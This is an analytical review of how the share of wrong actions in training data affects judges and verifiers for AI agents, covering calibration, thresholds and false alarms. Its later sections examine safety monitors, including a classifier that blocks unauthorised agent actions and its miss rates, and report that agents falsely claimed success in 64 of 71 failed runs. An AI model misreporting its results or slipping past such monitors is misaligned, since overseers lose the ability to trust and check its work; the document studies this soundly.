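Studies of real data have mostly found no such gain. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained medical models on ten datasets covering more than 600,000 patients. Balancing to 1:1 changed the AUROC by −0.002 when they duplicated rare cases, −0.004 when they deleted common ones and −0.01 with SMOTE. The predicted probabilities got worse, with the Brier score rising by between 0.029 and 0.080. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the technique, cites a similar result from 1,566 models built on health records. None of the 71 experimental studies it examined reported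 a measure of calibration, which helps explain why the damage often goes unnoticed.

The results for decision trees are slightly more favourable. Liu found that SMOTE raised the average AUROC from 0.850 to 0.867 and duplication raised it to 0.863, while deletion lowered it to 0.839. Deletion also did by far the most harm to calibration. On a dataset with 70 common cases for each rare one, it raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mostly to the fact that only about 50 training examples remained, because a comparison model with equally few examples did just as badly. But that model's training set was balanced too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the small training set from the effect of the equal split. The equal split could account for the whole increase, because a model that had learned nothing from balanced data would output 0.5 for every case,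 and with 1.4% of cases positive, its calibration error would be 0.49.

Most judges are neural networks, so the closest evidence comes from Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, where missing a case is much worse than a false alarm. In one version, each X-ray with pneumonia counted 99 times as much in the training penalty as one without it, which has the same effect as balancing a dataset in which 1% of examples are positive. In the other, they trained without weights and adjusted the predictions afterwards. The second version did better on the weighted penalty, which the first had been trained to minimize, in all five runs and after every pass through the data. A similar comparison on everyday images had the same result.

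Autor and colleagues explain that heavy weights push nearly all predictions towards "pneumonia", so telling the intermediate cases apart does little to reduce the network's penalty. This suggests that a developer with plenty of example errors could train with errors at their natural rate and adjust the scores or the threshold later. But recognising pneumonia is different from judging whether a tap fits an instruction, so experiments that vary the share of errors in a judge's training set are a better guide.

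### GAIA's equal split and its agents' error rates

For GAIA, an equal split was close to the agents' actual error rate. UI-TARS 1.5 failed on 44.2% of steps in the harder version of AndroidControl and 67.1% in GUI-Odyssey. UI-TARS 1.0, the other source of training errors, failed on 41.8% and 56.7%. The four rates average 52%. They come from test data, and they somewhat overstate how often the agents were wrong because they count any action that differs from the recording as a failure.

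The table shows what GAIA's scores would mean at different error rates if the formula held exactly. In the easier version of AndroidControl, the agent also gets an instruction for each step. The last row is hypothetical.

| Agent and task | Error rate | A score of 0.2 means | A score of 0.9 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 1.5, AndroidControl, easier | 27.8% | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| UI-TARS 1.5, AndroidControl, harder | 44.2% | 0.17 | 0.88 |
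| UI-TARS 1.5, GUI-Odyssey | 67.1% | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o, GUI-Odyssey | 88.6% | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| An agent that seldom errs | 5% | 0.01 | 0.32 |

An equal split can also make scores too low. GPT-4o was wrong so often on GUI-Odyssey that an action with a score of only 0.2 would more likely be wrong than right. GPT-4o's errors also differ from those of UI-TARS, and the formula can't account for that difference.

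The error rate of UI-TARS 1.5 ranges from 28% to 67%, depending on the tasks and how much guidance it gets, so no single balance of correct and wrong training examples would suit it everywhere. For the two harder sets of tasks, the GAIA judge's scores need only a modest adjustment. But for an agent that errs on 5% of its steps, two-thirds of the actions with a score of 0.9 would be correct.

### Balance within tasks, agents and action types

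Even when half the actions in a training set are wrong, that share can vary widely between parts of the set. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 800 on easy screens and 200 on hard ones, and 100 of the 1,000 are wrong. A developer can balance the whole set by randomly deleting correct actions until only 100 of them remain, or balance the easy and hard screens separately.

| | Easy screens | Hard screens |
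|---|---|---|
| Actions taken | 800 | 200 |
| Wrong actions | 16 | 84 |
| Error rate | 2% | 42% |
| Training share, balanced overall | 16% | 87% |
| Training share, balanced for each kind of screen | 50% | 50% |

If correct and wrong examples are balanced only across the whole dataset, a judge could ignore the action and call everything on a hard screen wrong. It would classify 86% of the training examples correctly and have an AUROC of 0.86. But it could not help choose between eight proposed actions for the same screen, because it would give them all the same score. Test data with the same make-up as the training data would not expose this problem.

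GAIA's judge must have learned more than this, since it helped agents choose between proposals for the same step. But some of its test accuracy could come from recognising difficult screens. Wang and colleagues balanced each of their two source datasets separately, with 51% wrong actions in both, so recognising which dataset a screenshot came from could not help the judge. The share of wrong actions could still vary between tasks, apps or action types within each dataset.

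Separate balancing removes the shortcut, but it also removes the information that the agent in the example fails more often on hard screens. Someone deciding which actions to check by hand would want the score to reflect that. It also breaks Elkan's condition, because it changes the mix of correct actions. Hard screens account for 13% of the agent's correct actions but 84% of those left in the training set. A single correction for the overall error rate of 10% would turn a score of 0.5 into 0.10 on every screen, but the right values are 0.02 on easy screens and 0.42 on hard ones. Each kind of screen therefore needs its own correction, based on its own estimated error rate.

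With overall balance, a single correction turns the training shares of 16% and 87% into the true rates of 2% and 42%. Overall balance is therefore more convenient for a judge that raises flags, as long as the screens that are difficult in training are also difficult in use. Separate balancing makes more sense for a judge that only chooses between proposals for the same step, because the difficulty of the screen can't help it choose.

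Some differences between groups come only from how the developer collected the data. King and Zeng give the example of a study that takes its liver cancer patients from a hospital and its healthy people from the general population. The model may then learn who tends to seek medical care. They suggest taking the healthy group from people who had the same test and turned out not to have cancer. A judge's training set has the same flaw if the wrong actions come mostly from one agent and the correct ones from another, or from people. The judge can then learn to recognise the agent by how it writes its actions.

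An action's type can also reveal its label. If, say, clicks were 50% of the correct actions in GAIA and 64% of the wrong ones, being a click would by itself raise an action's score from 0.50 to 0.56. If opening an app were 5% of the correct actions and 13% of the wrong ones, an action that opened an app would start at 0.72, before the judge had considered which app the task required.

Taking correct and wrong examples from the same agent at the same step would remedy all these differences. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) comes close to this. It sampled 100 solutions to each problem from one model and labelled each by its final answer, so a single problem could supply both correct and wrong examples in the same style. It did not make the numbers equal, so a problem that the model solved 90 times out of 100 would give nine correct examples for each wrong one.

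This becomes harder as agents improve. If an agent errs on 5% of its actions and proposes eight at each step, about a third of the steps would have both correct and wrong proposals if errors were independent. In practice fewer would, because errors cluster on hard steps. Using only the mixed steps would therefore leave a small training set made up mostly of hard steps.

Even a perfectly balanced training set would not make a judge equally reliable on easy and hard steps. In *Variation in Verification*, language models that checked solutions rejected more of the correct ones as problems got harder, while the share of wrong solutions they caught showed no consistent trend. One reason is that the models often compared a solution with their own answer, which was more often wrong on hard problems. A developer therefore also needs to measure the false-alarm rate separately for hard steps.

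## Experiments with the share of wrong actions in training

### A phone agent that checks its last action

In *Don't Act Blindly*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) varied the share of failed actions in the training data of VeriGUI, a phone agent developed at Baidu. At each step, VeriGUI judges whether its last action had the expected effect, chooses the next action, and predicts what that action will change on the screen. It uses this prediction to judge the action at the next step.

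To simulate a failure, Zhang and colleagues took a recorded step from AndroidControl and had GPT-4o write a plausible wrong version of the person's action. They put the wrong action in the agent's history but kept the screen from before the action. The agent should answer that nothing changed and then take the correct action. Slightly misplaced taps made up 30% of the wrong actions, the wrong type of action 25%, the wrong element 20%, waiting instead of acting 15%, and taps on blank space 10%.

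They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with four different shares of these failures:

| Simulated failures in training | Recovered from a failure | Repeated the failed action | Step success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.7% | 30.4% | 42.6% |
| 10% | 30.3% | 29.6% | 42.1% |
| 30% | 45.5% | 26.5% | 41.7% |
| 50% | 45.4% | 27.1% | 39.2% |

An agent counts as having recovered if its next action matches the recorded one. The untrained model recovered 35.0% of the time, so training on successes alone made it worse at recovering. A 10% share of failures barely helped, and raising the share from 30% to 50% lowered step success by 2.5 points without improving recovery.

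That drawback has at least two possible causes. If the total number of examples stayed the same, the agent had fewer ordinary steps to learn from. It may also have started to detect failures that hadn't happened. The false-alarm rate would help distinguish these causes, but Zhang and colleagues don't report it.

The default share of 30% is a reasonable choice for this model, but the experiment is too small to support a general rule. It covers one 3-billion-parameter model and four shares, so the best share could be well above or below 30%. The number of failures also rises with the share, so a 10% share of a much larger dataset might have worked just as well.

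Zhang and colleagues made the test failures the same way as the training failures, and in all of them the screen stays the same. They defend this choice by citing a study of 1,265 task runs in which repeated ineffective actions accounted for 72.3% of failures. But many wrong taps change the screen. In the timer task, for example, tapping the wrong digit enters that digit.

The final VeriGUI models did better than their untrained versions on live tasks, which have a wider range of failures. On AndroidWorld, the 3B model completed 12.6% of tasks, compared with 6.1% before training, and the 7B model completed 25.1%, compared with 14.9%. Both also improved on MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks. However, the final models had also learned from ordinary steps and gone through reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues did not test a model trained without failures on the live tasks, so the results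 don't show how much the simulated failures contributed or which share works best.

### Ranking and calibration at different shares

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reports a more informative test, with a separate judge and real errors. The judge reads a coding agent's whole run and predicts whether it solved the task. It was trained on labels from software tests. The researchers varied the ratio of successful to failed runs in the training data from 2:1 to 1:8, while keeping the total number of runs fixed.

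Each version was evaluated on two agents' runs of 500 tasks, with 32 runs per task. The agents were Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which fails on about 48% of its runs, and Qwen3-Coder-Max, which fails on 33%.

| Failed runs in training | AUROC, Flash | Calibration error, Flash | AUROC, Max | Calibration error, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.805 | 0.080 | 0.755 | 0.121 |
| 50% | 0.782 | 0.132 | 0.734 | 0.157 |
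| 67% | 0.789 | 0.235 | 0.736 | 0.371 |
| 80% | 0.789 | 0.185 | 0.742 | 0.299 |
| 89% | 0.778 | 0.349 | 0.738 | 0.541 |

The quality of the ranking hardly depends on the share of failed runs in training. The version trained with 33% failed runs gave the best ranking for both agents, but there is no clear trend between 50% and 89%. Calibration gets much worse as the share rises.

The prior-correction formula would predict most of that damage. If a judge is calibrated on its training data, changing the share alone can cause a calibration error of at most the gap between the training share and the error rate in use. When 89% of the training actions are wrong, this gap is 0.41 for Flash and 0.56 for Max, slightly more than the measured errors. But at 67%, the measured errors are larger than the gaps, which are 0.18 and 0.34, and at 80% the measured errors fall. Something else must have differed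 between the training runs, and correcting for the share would not remove the error it caused.

Shum and colleagues chose the 2:1 ratio partly because it needs fewer failed runs, but it gave no consistent advantage when the judge picked the best of 32 runs. Across the ratios, the success rate for Flash ranged from 60.2% to 62.0%, a difference of nine tasks. The best result for Max came when 80% of the judge's training runs were failures. The amount of data mattered more. A judge trained on 500 examples had a calibration error of 0.481, seven times that of a judge trained on 100,000.

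An agent trained with a poorly calibrated judge's scores as its reward solved 12.0% of the tasks in one test, compared with 20.4% for an agent trained with the paper's final judge. Failed runs made up 67% of the poorly calibrated judge's training data, but that judge was trained on only 5,000 examples, all from one source, so the share of failed runs may not explain the poor result.

*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeated solutions that contained a wrong step in the training data for a process reward model. The data had about 5,000 solutions to problems with images, and 21% of the steps were wrong. Without repetition, picking the best of eight answers gave 74.8% accuracy on MathVista, a set of 1,000 problems. Including the solutions with a wrong step twice or five times gave 75.2%, and including them ten times gave 74.9%. *Athena* recommends doubling, but a gain of four problems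 is too small to support this. Repeating a whole solution also repeats its correct steps, so the share of wrong steps rose less than the repetition suggests.

Theory doesn't provide a general case for an equal split either. *Restoring balance* (2024) derives that an equal split gives the best performance on the training set, but only for a simple model under idealised conditions, including unlimited data.

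### Why some judges accept most wrong steps

Most training sets for process reward models contain far more correct steps than wrong ones. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that this imbalance makes judges too lenient. They examined PRM800K, a large set of human-labelled steps in maths solutions. In it, 14.2% of the solutions are correct, but 73.1% of the steps are, because one wrong step can make a whole solution wrong.

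On PRMBench, a test of step-level judges, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepts 95.4% of correct steps but catches only 30.7% of wrong ones. *PRMBench* (2025) reports two other judges that accept over 95% of correct steps and catch about 17% of wrong ones.

Training data with fewer wrong steps than correct ones would push a judge toward missing errors if the threshold stayed at 0.5. Going from 26.9% wrong steps to an equal split multiplies the odds of "wrong" by 2.7, which raises an error score of 0.27 to 0.5. The imbalance can therefore explain missed errors with scores between 0.27 and 0.5, but not those with lower scores.

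There are also several reasons to doubt that the skew in PRM800K is the main cause. One is that the Qwen judge learned from different data. According to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), its labels came from sampling continuations of each step and having a larger model check the results. Those labels may be skewed too, since 81% of the steps in a similar set made for Athena were correct, but the 73.1% figure doesn't describe them.

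The share of errors a judge catches also depends on the test. *SCAN* reports that the same Qwen judge caught between 55% and 72% of errors on the four parts of ProcessBench, where it has to find the first wrong step in a solution. PRMBench includes subtler faults, and *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists redundancy and circular logic among the benchmark's categories. A judge that checks whether each step is true is unlikely to reject a redundant one.

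Errors are also fairly rare in PRMBench. The Qwen judge missed 9,109 wrong steps, or 69.3% of them, so about 13,100 of the benchmark's 83,456 labelled steps (16%) must be wrong. At this error rate, even a well-calibrated judge could miss many errors with a threshold of 0.5, as the tumour model trained on unbalanced data did.

Wrong labels can produce the same pattern. *SCAN* includes a judge trained only on labels inferred from continuations. These labels often miss errors that a later step repairs. The judge accepted at least 94% of correct solutions on every part of ProcessBench, but caught only 46% of errors on the easiest part and 4% on the hardest.

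To test directly whether balanced data improves the judge, Agrawal and colleagues trained the Qwen judge further on equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, with the usual cross-entropy loss. The share of errors it missed fell only from 69.3% to 67.3%. The extra training may have been too short to undo what the judge had learned from its original 1.5 million examples, but the result gives little support to the idea that skewed data explains most of the misses.

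### Weighting the examples

A developer can change the balance without discarding anything by giving wrong examples more weight in the loss. Suppose a fraction p of the examples that look alike to the judge are wrong, and each wrong example counts w times. The average penalty for a score s is then

−w p ln s − (1 − p) ln(1 − s)

which is smallest when

s / (1 − s) = w × p / (1 − p)

Giving wrong examples a weight of w in training multiplies the judge's odds that an example is wrong by w, just as having w times as many wrong examples would. For PRM800K, a weight of 2.7 has the effect of an equal split. For an agent that errs on 5% of its actions, the weight would be 19. Dividing the judge's odds by the weight afterwards restores the original base rate.

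The two methods have the same ideal score, but they don't train equally well. Weighting doesn't add wrong actions to training batches that have few or none. With a weight of 19, a correct action mislabelled as wrong also counts as much as 19 correct examples. Applying the weights after training also worked better in the X-ray experiment by Autor and colleagues.

*NEEDLEWORK* (2026) trains a verifier to check whether a robot's actions connect a starting point to a goal. The training data has seven wrong pairs of start and goal for every correct one, but each class gets half of the total weight. The verifier thus trains on a wide variety of wrong pairs, while its scores should reflect an equal split rather than the actual 87.5% wrong. The paper sets the initial threshold separately, aiming to accept 1% of wrong pairs.

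Rewards can have a similar effect in reinforcement learning. When VeriGUI reports whether its last action worked, it gains 1 point for being right, loses 2 for missing a failure and loses 0.5 for a false alarm. Reporting a failure therefore earns more on average whenever the model estimates the probability of failure at above one third. Adding this reward raised recovery from 44.9% to 48.1% without changing the share of failures in the data, but Zhang and colleagues didn't compare it with a reward that treats both mistakes equally.

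### Pairing correct and wrong steps

Agrawal and colleagues' own remedy, called PRISM, trains the judge on pairs, as V-Droid does. Each pair has the same problem and the same earlier steps, followed by one correct and one wrong next step. If the judge gives them scores r₊ and r₋ for being correct, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(r₊ − r₋), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Every pair contains one correct step and one wrong step, so the classes are always balanced, and a judge can't use the problem's difficulty to tell which step is wrong.

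The pair loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the correct step gets 0.85 and the wrong one 0.80, the pair loss is 0.67. Cross-entropy would total 1.77, mostly because the wrong step's score is so far from 0. If the scores drop to 0.45 and 0.40, the pair loss is still 0.67, but a system that accepts steps scoring at least 0.5 would now reject both steps instead of accepting both. Because the pair loss doesn't fix the overall level of the scores, prior correction has no known training share to start from.

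PRM800K's labels yielded about 26,000 pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues used a method they call temporal lookahead, which takes a later step from the same solution and treats it as a wrong next step. For example, when solving a quadratic equation, stating the final root is a wrong next step if the simplifications before it are missing. This raised the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels.

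These extra wrong steps are a kind of injected error. They are relevant to the problem and written in the same style as the correct steps, so they leave few traces of editing. But a later step isn't always wrong. A competent solver may skip an obvious line, and a phone agent can often fill in a form's fields in any order. Training on such pairs would teach a judge to reject valid shortcuts.

PRISM also orders the pairs by difficulty. Training starts with pairs in which the judge already scores the correct step more than 0.5 higher, then moves on to smaller gaps. Agrawal and colleagues discard pairs in which the judge scores the wrong step higher, which they consider too hard to learn from reliably. This may remove bad labels, but it removes the clearest examples of the judge's mistakes too.

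The table shows the results on PRMBench. Agrawal and colleagues call the misses false positives.

| Further training of the Qwen judge | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Pair loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| The same, ordered by difficulty | 60.6% | 7.2% |
| Cross-entropy, 132,000 pairs with lookahead | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| PRISM: pair loss, 132,000 pairs with lookahead, ordered | 47.1% | 12.7% |

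Misses fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, but false alarms tripled. Because most steps are correct, the judge rejected about two more correct steps for each additional error it caught.

Lowering the threshold on the original judge's error scores would also have reduced misses and raised false alarms. A rough calculation suggests that this change could account for nearly all of the improvement. The calculation assumes that the error scores of correct and wrong steps, on a suitable scale, follow two bell curves of equal width, and uses the original judge's two rates to work out how far apart the curves are. With its threshold moved to give 12.7% false alarms, the original judge would catch 51% to 53% of wrong steps, depending on which of two slightly inconsistent published figures one uses for its original false alarms. PRISM catches 52.9%. On the same assumption, both judges have an AUROC of about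 0.80.

The real scores may not follow such curves. Agrawal and colleagues plot misses against false alarms over a range of thresholds and find a better trade-off for PRISM, which suggests that ranking improved somewhat. They don't report an AUROC, which would measure how much it improved.

Their ProcessBench results look more like a change of threshold. The column labels are inconsistent, but the figures fit a judge that, after the third round of training, caught 2 to 6 points more of the errors and accepted 3 to 13 points fewer of the fully correct solutions. F1, which on this benchmark combines those two rates, rose slightly on one of the four parts and fell on the other three.

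PRISM did better at choosing between solutions, where ranking matters more than a fixed threshold. Agrawal and colleagues report higher accuracy in maths and coding, both when PRISM was used to pick among finished solutions and when it guided the search step by step. As a reward for training a small model, it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 31.2% to 42.5%, but accuracy fell slightly on two harder sets. These gains are the best evidence that the ranking improved, although the MATH-500 comparison used only 100 problems, so differences of several points could arise by chance.

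Some of PRISM's advantage over the original Qwen judge on PRMBench may come from training on similar material, because PRISM's pairs come from PRM800K, the dataset used to build the benchmark. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves judges trained on PRM800K out of its PRMBench comparison because of this shared source.

The comparison between losses is more convincing. Trained on the same balanced data, judges using cross-entropy missed 67.3% of errors, and those using the pair loss missed 61.8%. But this shows better ranking only if their false-alarm rates were similar, and in the main table the pair loss increased false alarms as well as catching more errors.

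### Keeping the natural share

The simplest alternative is to train on the examples in their natural proportions and choose the threshold afterwards. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) does this for judges of reasoning steps. It tries a range of thresholds for each judge and keeps the one with the highest F1 on validation data. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) chooses a threshold on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench and applies it to the harder parts as well.

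Choosing the judge's threshold on labelled actions makes comparisons between judges fairer, keeps every correct example, and takes almost no work to redo when the agent changes. But the labelled actions must resemble those the judge will see in use. A threshold chosen on easy problems may be wrong for hard ones, because the judge's scores and the error rate can both differ.

A new threshold also can't make up for too few errors to learn from. The lowest share of failures in Shum and colleagues' experiment was 33%, so its nearly flat AUROC is little evidence about training on data in which 5% of actions are wrong. VeriGUI's recovery jumped as the share of wrong actions rose from 10% to 30%, which suggests that low shares can be a problem, at least for a small model. A developer with a reliable agent could first collect more errors while keeping all the correct actions, and then check on held-out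 data whether balancing improves the AUROC.

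## False alarms, thresholds and selection at real error rates

Developers often test a judge on data as balanced as its training set. Wu and colleagues kept correct and wrong actions at 1:1 in OS-Critic Bench so that a judge couldn't score well with a trivial strategy. Where wrong actions are rarer, most of the same judge's alarms can be false even if it is still good at choosing between actions.

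### One judge at four error rates

GAIA's first judge classified 83% of its test actions correctly. Wang and colleagues don't say how its mistakes divide between misses and false alarms, so suppose that it catches 83% of wrong actions and flags 17% of correct ones. If a share e of an agent's actions are wrong,

alarm precision = 0.83e / [0.83e + 0.17(1 − e)]

| Error rate | Errors caught per 1,000 actions | False alarms per 1,000 actions | Alarm precision |
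|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 415 | 85 | 83% |
| 20% | 166 | 136 | 55% |
| 5% | 42 | 162 | 20% |
| 1% | 8 | 168 | 5% |

At an error rate of 1%, this judge raises about 20 false alarms for every error it catches.

False alarms also add up over a run. If a judge wrongly flags 17% of correct steps and its alarms are independent, 98% of faultless 20-step runs will draw at least one (1 − 0.83²⁰). If the alarms were all concentrated in the same runs, for instance those in one unfamiliar app, only 17% of faultless runs would have any, but every step in those runs would have one. Real judges fall between these two cases.

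### How often strong agents err

The lower rows of the table apply to today's best agents. *AgentAtlas* (2026) lists the top score on OSWorld as 12.2% in 2024 and 82.6% in 2026. On WebArena, a set of web tasks, the top score rose from 14.4% to 74.3%. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% on OSWorld, compared with 72.4% for people, according to a comparison compiled in *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026).

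These are scores for whole tasks, and the error rate per action is lower than the failure rate per task. Kumar and colleagues' own agent failed 71 of 361 tasks and took 6,883 actions in total. If each failed run contains at least one wrong action, at least 1% of the actions were wrong. The rate is probably higher, since failed runs can contain several errors and successful runs can contain some too.

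*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) directly counts the errors made by agents that search for information and write up the results. Annotators marked 17.4% of segments in failed runs and 6.3% in successful runs as errors. If an agent failed a fifth of its runs and all runs were equally long, 8.5% of its segments would be errors. An error rate between 1% and 10% per action is therefore a reasonable guess for a strong agent, though the rate will be higher on unusually hard tasks.

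Rates this low are hard to measure. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts independently labelled every step of agents' runs and disagreed on 10.9% of the steps, which is more than the error rate of many strong agents. Some apparent false alarms will therefore be actions that another expert would have called wrong.

### Which test results carry over

The OS-Oracle judge catches 50% of wrong actions and flags 14% of correct ones on its balanced test. The table shows what its other results would be if only 5% of the actions were wrong and those two rates stayed the same.

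| Measure | 50% of actions wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 50% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 14% | 14% |
| Accuracy | 68% | 84% |
| Alarm precision | 78% | 16% |
| F1, with correct actions as positives | 73% | 91% |
| F1, with wrong actions as positives | 61% | 24% |

Accuracy rises even though the judge is no better. F1 rises with one class as the positive class and falls with the other, so a published F1 is hard to interpret without knowing which class counts as positive and the error rate of the test. AUROC stays the same because it compares wrong actions with correct ones regardless of how many there are of each. Calibration error and the Brier score change.

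The same effect can hide a high miss rate. Agrawal and colleagues report that 89% of the steps the original Qwen judge accepts are correct, although it misses 69% of the wrong ones. Together with the judge's false-alarm rate, these figures imply that about 86% of all the steps are correct, so accepting every step would do almost as well by this measure.

A judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate on a test apply to an agent only if that agent's correct and wrong actions resemble those in the test. A stronger agent may make fewer errors but subtler ones, and the judge would then catch a smaller share of them.

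### Setting the threshold from costs

Elkan's rule sets the threshold for blocking an action or alerting a person by comparing the expected loss from flagging the action with the expected loss from letting it through. If the action is wrong with probability p, letting it through has an expected loss of p times the loss from a miss, and flagging it has an expected loss of (1 − p) times the loss from a false alarm. The action is worth flagging when flagging has the lower expected loss. The rule needs a true probability, so a badly calibrated judge leads to bad decisions even if it ranks actions well.

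A judge that gives only a verdict has no threshold to adjust. It is worth using if the misses it prevents would do more harm than the false alarms it adds. For the judge in the worked example, a miss must do at least 3.9 times as much harm as a false alarm when the error rate is 5%, and at least 20 times as much when it is 1%.

If the judge gives scores, the developer can raise the threshold instead. Suppose a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, and the scores of correct and wrong actions follow two bell curves of equal width, chosen to match the worked example. The table shows the total harm per 1,000 actions, counting each false alarm as 1.

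| Error rate | No judge | Threshold for balanced data | Threshold for the actual error rate | Catch rate and false-alarm rate at the last threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 442 | 390 | 92% and 30% |
| 5% | 450 | 238 | 214 | 71% and 9% |
| 1% | 90 | 184 | 69 | 38% and 1.4% |

At an error rate of 1%, using the judge with its balanced threshold costs twice as much as having no judge. A suitable threshold saves about a quarter of the cost, but the judge then misses most errors. At 5%, the balanced threshold is only slightly worse than the best one, so a rough estimate of the error rate is good enough.

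### A second look at flagged actions

Moving the threshold reduces either misses or false alarms but increases the other. A second check on only the flagged actions can greatly improve this trade-off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system for the company's coding agent. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a written set of rules, blocks dangerous actions that the user did not authorise. It first gives a quick yes or no, with a bias towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reads the same input again and reasons before deciding.

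On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, the first stage had a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, and the full system had a rate of 0.4%. On 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the first stage had a miss rate of 6.6%, and the full system had a rate of 17%. The second stage removed about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also cleared about 11% of the bad actions that the first stage had caught.

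The final catch rate is 83%, the same as in the worked example, but the false-alarm rate is about 40 times lower. At an error rate of 1%, alarm precision would be 68% instead of 5%. Dangerous actions are probably rarer than that, and precision would fall to 17% at an error rate of 0.1%.

The miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 9% to 30%. The system missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Leaking data is a different kind of error, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but a test on the synthetic attempts alone would have given a much lower miss rate.

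Anthropic also limits the disruption from false alarms. The agent receives the reason for the block and tries another way to do the task, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user. An agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 120 actions at a 17% false-alarm rate, and after about 5,000 at 0.4%.

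People review frequent alarms poorly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, each session included one request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Still, if people dismiss most of a judge's alarms, the judge's catch rate overstates how many errors the whole system stops.

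The share of sessions in which a judge blocks an action is a poor measure of the judge's value. At Gusto, one of the companies that use auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the system is useful. But a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action would produce the same share in sessions with about 26 checked actions and no errors.

### Alarms that build up over a run

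Kumar and colleagues built CURA, a system that raises an alarm when signs of trouble accumulate over a run, rather than judging single actions. Such a monitor is useful because agents rarely report their own failures. Of the 71 failed runs, 64 ended with the agent claiming success, and the agent never used its option to declare failure.

At each step, CURA combines six signals into a number S. They include how much the agent writes, how often it uses phrases such as "not working", and how unexpected the next screen is. CURA then updates a running total:

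W = max(0, previous W + S − 0.5)

The total stays near zero while the signals are normal and grows if they remain high. CURA raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Kumar and colleagues chose the threshold using only successful runs, so that the share of such runs with a false alarm would stay below a set limit. The alarm precision in the table is calculated from their 290 successful and 71 failed runs.

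| Limit on false alarms | Actual false-alarm rate | Catch rate | Alarm precision | Median steps left after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28% | 74% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42% | 61% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 61% | 48% | 19 |

The catch rates were three to five points lower on runs that weren't used to set the threshold. A limit on the false-alarm rate also doesn't guarantee precision. If the agent failed only 5% of its runs, precision in the middle row would drop from 61% to 25%. The limit also stops holding when the agent changes. The false-alarm rate tripled when Kumar and colleagues applied the same threshold to runs with a stronger model as the planner.

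CURA mostly catches long runs in which the agent struggles. With the 10% limit, it missed all five failures in media-player and document tasks, which tended to end quickly and without visible trouble. A judge of single actions could help catch such failures, but a weak one won't. Kumar and colleagues also used a cheap language model to judge whether a single screenshot violated expectations, and its AUROC for predicting failure was 0.497, no better than chance.

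How the system responds to an alarm matters as much as the alarm's precision. If it stopped each run at the alarm, with a 10% false-alarm rate, it would save 28% of the agent's output but lower the success rate from 80.3% to 72.3%. The success rate would fall because false alarms stop runs that would have succeeded, and stopping a failing run doesn't complete its task.

Kumar and colleagues instead had Claude Opus 5 step in after an alarm, either to correct the agent or to make it plan again. When they reran 70 of the failed tasks this way, 23 succeeded. They also reran the 46 successful tasks that had triggered a false alarm, and eight of those failed. The net gain was 15 tasks, which raised the success rate to 84.5%. This estimate is probably too high, because they reran nearly all the failures but only a sixth of the successes, so more tasks could change from failure to success by chance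 than the reverse.

### Blocking an action and trying again

OS-Oracle checks each action before it runs. If the judge rejects an action, the agent proposes another, with up to three attempts. Wu and colleagues tested this with two agents and three judges. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Agent and tasks | No judge | OS-Oracle | GUI-Critic-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OSWorld | 29.2 | 31.0 | 24.2 | 28.5 |
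| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, AndroidWorld | 31.6 | 33.6 | 31.0 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, OSWorld | 5.0 | 11.6 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, AndroidWorld | 22.4 | 31.9 | 29.4 | 24.0 |

OS-Oracle helped in all four cases, but the rise from 29.2% to 31.0% is only about seven tasks and could be chance. The gains for Qwen2.5-VL-72B are more convincing. Wu and colleagues say UI-TARS gained less because it follows instructions poorly and so is less able to use feedback. Error rates may also contribute. Qwen completed far fewer OSWorld tasks on its own, so it probably made more errors there, and a larger share of the judge's alarms would have been right.

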